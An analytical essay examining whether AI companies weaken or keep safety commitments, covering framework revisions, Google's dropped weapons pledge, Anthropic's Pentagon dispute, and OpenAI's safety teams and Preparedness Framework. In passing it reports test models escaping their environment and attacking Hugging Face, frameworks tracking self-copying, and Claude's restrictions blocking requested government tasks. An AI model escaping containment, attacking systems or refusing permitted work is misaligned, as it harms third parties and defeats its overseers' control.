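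Meta's April 2026 revision is harder to classify. It has 57 additions, more than any other revision in the study, and slightly more strengthenings than weakenings. But it changed the consequence of reaching Meta's "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which Meta disclosed in its changelog. The change is smaller than those phrases suggest, because staff were already supposed to reduce the risk to moderate under the old framework, and before deploying such a model Meta must now have strong evidence that the safeguards would withstand attack. Zhu coded the change as moving in both directions, which the study counts as a weakening.

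Meta had been less open a year earlier. In March 2025 it replaced its framework file with an altered one under the same version number, so a reader who had saved the original would have had no reason to look for a new one. The original covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the replacement dropped "match or". Zhu found nine such replacements across the twelve developers, but the only material changes were in Meta's file.

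Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which its changelog described as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This is typical of partly announced changes, in that readers learn that the interval changed but have to compare the two documents to find out that it doubled. Microsoft's strict rate of 86% was the highest in the study, but it is based on only 21 changes.

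All of these frameworks were weak to begin with. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would score 54%. The researchers also caution that a company can tighten its internal procedures while simplifying its public text, so weaker wording doesn't prove that its practices have weakened.

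### Promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts graded the areas they knew, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

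The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own. But in the detailed findings, the judgements about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta come from a single reviewer, so they are weaker evidence than the summary suggests. The judgement about Meta is also debatable, because the company's new text still forbids release until the safeguards have reduced the risk.

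The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the question. It writes in its summary that it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and the panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. The panel argued that a promise to pause must not depend on what competitors do. Someone who finds conditional promises more realistic could agree that the texts changed and still think the grades too harsh.

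The index is also not independent of the other studies. The institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the research organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their work, and Zhu used some of the same group's examples to calibrate the coding. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

Axios printed no response from the four companies accused of retreating. The only company reply came from Mistral, a French developer that finished last in the index. Mistral said the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, because their customers build in their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about its grade, but Mistral has no published framework to weaken.

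By the time of the index, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed slowing or pausing development if other leading developers, including Chinese ones, did the same at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Google DeepMind's chief executive had also expressed support for a pause. Such an offer makes sense in an assurance game, where each company would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. But it requires nothing of the companies until someone negotiates the agreement, and the Future of Life Institute points out that they had not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

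### Whether companies keep promises they haven't rewritten

Compliance is a separate matter from revision, and comparing versions of a text can't measure it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight promises that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting their limitations, and protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The paper divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and gives a company a point for an item only if the company itself had published adequate evidence by the end of 2024.

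The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

A company that missed a point may still have kept its promise, because the researchers gave points only where they found adequate public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and most of the promises did not require them to publish anything. High scores can also mislead, since companies that make no audio or image models still got the points for labelling AI-generated audio and images. All sixteen companies met the item on reporting their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway.

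Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promises constrained the companies in practice. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify whether it changed their behavior. The scores also cover a single point in time, so they can't show whether compliance was improving or declining.

Vague wording made some of the promises hard to assess. The companies had promised, for example, to "empower" their trust and safety teams without specifying what that meant. Wang and colleagues looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and gave the point only to Google and Inflection. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not get the point.

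## Why did Google drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons?

Google's weapons pledge predated every safety framework and was simpler, with no capability threshold or required tests. Google named some kinds of work and promised to refuse them, so outsiders can look for contracts it turned down because of the promise.

### A protest, then a pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly with Google's technology. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. It published its AI Principles days later, as CBS News reported in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

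In the principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights

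Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions, but it also said it would adapt its approach as it learned. The pledge never ruled out military customers, since Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

### Did the pledge change any decisions?

Google had already decided to let the Maven contract lapse when it made the pledge, so Maven isn't evidence that the pledge constrained the company. It's also unclear whether the pledge would have forbidden Maven. Software that labels objects in drone footage may help someone choose a target, but Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time.

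The best evidence that the pledge was binding in practice comes from October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles. But it also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have, so it might have lost the bid anyway.

Project Nimbus showed that the words "principal purpose" could be interpreted in different ways. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google maintained that the contract was not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. Some employees thought the company was helping an army fight a war, and in April 2024 Google fired dozens of people after sit-ins at its offices. Both sides could cite Google's principles,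 because the purpose of cloud computing isn't to serve as a weapon, but "implementation" could be read to cover what a particular customer does with it.

The same ambiguity would have applied to Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. The pledge plainly ruled out building a missile guidance system, but was much less clear about selling the military a model that can summarise both logistics reports and lists of targets.

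### What changed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a shorter set. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*.

| Area | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Refuse, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | Weigh benefits against risks in all work |
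| Weapons | Refuse | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | Refuse if it violates international norms | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | Refuse if the purpose contravenes them | Stay consistent with them |

Quartz reported that Google replaced the list of refusals with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". A company can follow these procedures and still build a weapon. The commitment to international law doesn't prevent this either, because international law permits most weapons.

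Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, which gave companies a common baseline. There was also now a global competition for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

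The first two reasons do little to justify the change. The 2018 text already distinguished general-purpose technology from technology meant to injure people, and Hassabis and Manyika cited no outside framework that restricts weapons. The argument about democracies is stronger. Someone who believes that democratic armies will face opponents with AI can reasonably conclude that a leading developer should help them. But that is a reason to abandon the pledge's aim, and it doesn't show that Google had found a fault in how the rule worked.

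Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning red lines it had set for itself, and said this showed why voluntary principles can't substitute for binding law. Employees objected too, but the first public resignations came later, after Google had signed new contracts.

### What Google has agreed to since

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that ran on Gemini. The platform grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million a day in six months, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). The 2018 principles might have permitted much of this, since they allowed military work outside weapons.

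In April 2026 Google went further and agreed to let the military use Gemini on secret missions. The agreement covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, relayed in Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026). The terms were not published, so outsiders can't tell whether Google can enforce the exclusions or has only recorded what the Pentagon says it intends. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

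A Google director resigned over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October two Google DeepMind researchers left, and the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The protesters in 2018 got their way within about two months, but these departures have had no comparable effect.

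### Correction or retreat?

The six tests for telling a correction from a retreat give fairly consistent answers here.

1. The pledge had probably changed at least one decision, the withdrawal from JEDI. It may also have kept Google out of projects that never became public.
2. The new text permits what the old one forbade. Google could now build software that picks targets for an air strike, provided it judged the benefits to outweigh the risks and the use to be lawful.
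3. The change came five months before the Pentagon award and two weeks after a new US administration took office. That fits a company preparing to compete for defence work, but it doesn't prove that any particular contract was waiting.
4. Google disclosed the rewrite poorly. Hassabis and Manyika announced new principles and gave reasons, but their post doesn't mention weapons or surveillance. By the standard that Zhu applied to safety frameworks, the removal was partly announced at best.
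5. Google added nothing of equal force to the principles. The exclusions that Kyodo reported are narrower than the old rule, since they leave out weapons that a person controls and surveillance of people who aren't American.
6. Google needed nobody else's consent.

This looks like a retreat, and a case of re-decoupling if the pledge changed Google's decision about JEDI. The most likely explanation is that keeping the pledge meant giving up more sales, while managers had less reason to fear a staff revolt if they broke it. By 2025 the Pentagon wanted the general-purpose models that Google was already building, so the possible sales were much larger than those from one drone contract. Google had also fired staff who protested over Nimbus, which suggests that its managers feared revolts less than they had in 2018. Neither point is direct evidence of its executives' reasons, and they may also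 have sincerely changed their minds about defence.

### OpenAI removed its ban earlier

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It described the new policies as clearer and more specific to each service, which gave readers little reason to suspect that it had removed a ban. It later said that some national security work, such as securing software against attack, fitted its mission.

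OpenAI has a better case than Google for calling its change a correction, because its old wording did forbid harmless work for a military customer and it kept the ban on weapons. But that ban became harder to interpret as OpenAI's work moved closer to combat. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on defences against drones. It was one of the four companies in the July 2025 awards, and it announced another Pentagon deal in February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil that August, together with xAI's Grok, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

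### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic also sold to the military. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's July 2025 award was worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute, most of it uncontested, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

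Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its commercial customers. These terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Under this pressure Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing laws.

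On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

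Amodei replied on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

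Despite its rhetoric, the Pentagon had a serious argument that a military can't easily plan around a tool whose maker decides which lawful missions it can be used for. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to request exceptions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

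### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two statutes, which different courts review, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
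| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the government's action | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Part of the difference comes from the statutes. The procurement law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once the military was running it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

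The 2018 law is broader. Bot Mutiny explains that it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The appeals court's majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon couldn't be expected to use an old version forever. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" implied deceit, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

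The courts also disagreed about motive, and the wording of the statutes can't explain that disagreement. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. That fits the sequence of events, since Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without punishment. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had evidence that public criticism mattered too. Michael's memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the day after the formal designation he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain well why the Pentagon would bar a contractor from using Claude in an unrelated business.

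Judge Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from those wider measures, but the appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

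### Why did this limit hold?

The court rulings can't be why Anthropic first refused, because it refused before it sued. They may have made it easier to keep refusing, since the March injunction limited the damage while customers and investors were asking anxious questions. But Anthropic also kept its position after losing in Washington in April and again in September. Both courts were deciding how far the government could punish the company for keeping its limit, and neither had the job of enforcing the limit itself.

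The contract mattered more, because the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to change the terms, whereas Google could delete its weapons rule by editing a web page. Anthropic had to make an explicit decision by a deadline while the press watched, so it couldn't have made the wording vaguer without anyone noticing. But it could still have waived the limits at any time, because the contract restrained the Pentagon rather than Anthropic.

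Anthropic's identity probably explains most of its refusal. The company told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The claim served its case, but it is plausible because Anthropic recruits staff and wins customers partly on its reputation for caution. Giving in publicly would have put that reputation at risk. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that its stance appealed to the people it competes to hire.

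Identity can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the same month Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training unilaterally. One difference is that Anthropic lost revenue by refusing the Pentagon but could keep training stronger models. A pause would have stopped that training while its rivals continued. The weapons limits were also short and specific, so anyone could have seen Anthropic break them.

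Anthropic kept its limit on what it sells, but this did much less to limit what the military can do. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many of his other vendors had never raised its concerns. Google and OpenAI reached new agreements with the Pentagon within about two months of his deadline. If the exclusions in Google's agreement are enforceable, the Pentagon accepted from Google something close to what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. If they aren't, it found a more accommodating supplier. Amodei took the second view of OpenAI's deal and called its safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

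Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If they are right, the ruling makes it riskier for a developer to keep any limit that a military customer dislikes. The developer could lose far more than the contract it turned down, which was all Google had at stake when it withdrew from JEDI.

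## What happened to OpenAI's dedicated safety teams?

Google could keep its weapons pledge by turning down work. A promise to do safety research or testing requires staff and renewed funding in every budget, so a company can weaken it by cutting either one, without changing its written policy.

Larkfield's virus rule, for instance, needs biologists to run the tests, money for the outside laboratory, and someone who can tell the head of product that a launch has to wait. Larkfield can weaken each of these without changing the published rule. If it moves half the biologists to other jobs, the tests become less thorough. If it cuts the budget, the laboratory spends two days on the safeguards instead of two months. If the biologists start reporting to the head of product, they can still write a memo about their concerns, but it will go to the person who most wants to launch.

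Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI disbanded three teams that worked on safety or on the company's mission. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded a fourth, which the company denies. Comparing versions of a company's written commitments won't reveal changes like these. When outsiders do find out, the company has a believable innocent explanation, because companies often reorganise for ordinary reasons.

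### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI announced its superalignment team on 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They gave themselves four years to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Developers steered their models partly by having people judge the models' answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once the models were much smarter than the judges.

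The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would also train some misaligned models on purpose, to check that its methods could catch them. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI had no clear method for calculating the promised 20%, according to a source familiar with the team. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth.

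As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled that number every year. The yearly columns show thousands of chips, and a chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total (thousand chip-years) | Share of all OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
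| 20% of the July 2023 stock, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 stock, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the July 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

Only the first reading conflicts with the wording, since "secured to date" fixes the amount at the July 2023 level. The two least generous readings spread 20% of a single year's compute over four years, so the problem would get one-fifteenth as much compute as under the first reading.

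The timing matters as much as the total. The superalignment team lasted about ten months, so it ended during year 1, when its share could be anything from 1,000 to 20,000 chips, depending on how the promise is read. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1,000 chips and truthfully said the promise was on schedule.

"Secured" is ambiguous too, because it might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team. It called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so their compute could count as well. This ambiguity made the promise very hard to break, and outsiders should have given OpenAI less credit for it.

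### The team runs short

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. It depended on OpenAI's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

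Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". TechCrunch, as relayed by OODA Loop, also reported that OpenAI often denied the team even a fraction of the promised compute. Kahn and TechCrunch may have spoken to some of the same people.

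The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled and Altman returned, while Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

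If the five sources are right, the promise may have had some force while Sutskever was there to defend it, and OpenAI loosened it afterwards, which would be re-decoupling. If the other source is right, the promise probably never governed the budget, and this was ordinary decoupling from the start. Both accounts could be partly true if the shortage existed from the start and worsened after Sutskever left.

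Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, OpenAI began breaking up the team before its leaders resigned, so their resignations can't be the whole reason.

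Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. That view is reasonable, but it is a reason to give up much of the project for which OpenAI had promised the compute. OpenAI presented the reorganisation as a way to continue the project.

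### The promise changes in the retelling

OpenAI did not withdraw the 20% promise when it disbanded the team. That summer, five US senators asked the company whether it would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on "research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would, over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced by NDTV).

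Altman introduced this with the words "as we said last july", but OpenAI's 2023 promise was narrower. OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI could count that existing work towards the 20%. He also left out "secured to date", which, taken literally, would make the promise bigger. By Zhu's rules, a mixed change like this counts as a weakening. However, the senators had used the looser wording first, so Altman may have been following them.

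The original four-year period ends in July 2027. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept the promise unless it publishes how much compute it had in July 2023 and what it has counted as safety work since.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's next reorganisation was less bitter. Miles Brundage was the company's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as people. He told the executives and the board what OpenAI still needed to do. In October 2024 he announced his departure in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which also described the break-up of the AGI Readiness team. The team's economists would work under OpenAI's chief economist, and the others would join various teams. Some of its projects would go to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam.

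Brundage wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and thought he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what they needed to hear. He praised the company but wrote that neither it nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and he didn't expect its leaders to disagree. If they agreed, they still needed people to do the team's work.

At least one of those team members, Rosie Campbell, left. She testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said OpenAI let them look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Musk's lawyers called her to support their claim that OpenAI had strayed from its mission, so she wasn't a neutral witness. But her reason for leaving is easy to believe, and it shows how a company can lose safety work by dispersing a team without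 firing anyone.

The Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere.

It isn't clear how far the mission alignment team was a safety team. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted a company description of the team's purpose as keeping AI "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI also described it as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission. If the second description is accurate, OpenAI lost little protection by disbanding the team, and some of Brundage's projects had gone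 to a small group whose main job was explaining the company's mission. Achiam has since left OpenAI as well, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

Neither team appears to have had the power to delay a release, and OpenAI did not publicly promise either one anything as specific as the 20% it promised superalignment. This makes them weaker candidates for re-decoupling than the superalignment team.

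### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team had more direct influence on releases, because it assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, models OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

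The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for separate risks, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as part of "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public. Brockman said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech.

OpenAI then denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget corrected its story and apologised. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness.

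The Next Web kept its original article online below a note containing the denial, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. According to the note in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, separate senior people are in charge of separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a new head of preparedness to sit between the research leaders and Jain. If there isn't one, Jain has to combine the research leaders' findings while running the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

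### Embedded or scattered?

OpenAI's case for integration has support outside the company. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that separating superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who work beside the people building a model can hear about problems early, when they are easy to fix. A separate team also isn't guaranteed influence. Superalignment couldn't get enough chips, even with a famous leader and a public promise.

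Critics answer that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Axios noted that Google and Meta have also spread their safety staff across other teams, with the same argument about avoiding silos. But an embedded researcher may report to a manager whose success depends on the launch, which makes it personally risky to object.

Spreading safety work across teams can also mean that nobody sees all the results. Suppose Larkfield's biology lead finds that a new model can plan most of the work of making a virus, but can't obtain the materials. Its cybersecurity lead finds that the model can break into the ordering systems of small laboratories. Each result falls below its own threshold, and only someone who reads both will see that the model might get the materials through those ordering systems.

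OpenAI's explanation that it was integrating the teams is more believable for Preparedness than for superalignment. People who test for biological or cyber risks study models that OpenAI is about to release, so they benefit from working near the developers. Superalignment was research on systems that didn't exist yet, and a product team would have had little reason to make time for it.

Staffing figures would help show whether OpenAI has embedded its safety work in other teams. If it has, about as many people should still be doing that work a year later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024 because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count may miss people who do safety work as part of another job, which embedding would make more common. But part-time safety work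 is also the easiest kind to drop when a launch is late.

Compute would be better evidence than headcount if OpenAI said which work it included in the figure. A yearly figure for compute used for research on aligning superintelligence would show whether that research continued after OpenAI disbanded the team. A total for all "safety" work could stay the same even if that research had stopped.

If OpenAI postponed a launch because safety staff objected, that would be strong evidence that they have influence at the company. Altman and Brockman wrote in 2024 that OpenAI was willing to delay releases for safety, but sources told Fortune (2024) that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. The superalignment and Preparedness teams both still existed then, so having separate teams had not been enough to secure more time.

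Embedded staff also need a named person who collects their results and can act on them. OpenAI had not previously said publicly who was in charge of this work, so its naming of Jain supports its account. In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether Jain can stop a launch that Altman wants.

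## Did OpenAI's Preparedness Framework hold when a model reached its top threshold?

OpenAI has published rules on who can stop a launch in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews each model's test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides, and can do so without the group's involvement. The board can reverse the decision. So Jain can stop a launch that Altman wants only if Altman has handed her that decision or the board takes her side.

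In August 2026, OpenAI found that an unreleased model called Astra might be able to break into well-defended computer systems on its own. That capability was the framework's top threshold for cyberattacks, and the edition in force required OpenAI to "halt further development" when a model reached it. OpenAI paused part of its work for several weeks, declared its safeguards good enough, and released Astra in September.

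### The first edition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without help. OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in each category, both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

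For example, a model that could guide someone with one undergraduate biology course through making a known weapon would score high without safeguards. OpenAI could release it only after adding enough safeguards to bring the score down to medium, such as training the model to refuse these requests or offering it only to trusted customers.

The first edition also included checks on OpenAI. Independent auditors would examine the test results, staff would practise for emergencies at least once a year, and a dedicated Preparedness team would report monthly to the company's leaders and board.

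OpenAI illustrated the rules with a hypothetical case that resembles Astra's. In it, the Preparedness team forecasts that a model will become critical in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can keep the risk at high or below, and an outside audit confirms that the safeguards work before the model reaches the critical level.

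In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the framework was better than expected but vague in several places. He considered its critical thresholds too high and noted that it depended on people honouring its spirit rather than gaming its measurements.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came with the twelve-item changelog that Zhu later compared with the text. The main changes are below, each with a note on whether the changelog mentioned it.

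| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical | Yes |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Left to other policies | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | A subject for research | Yes |
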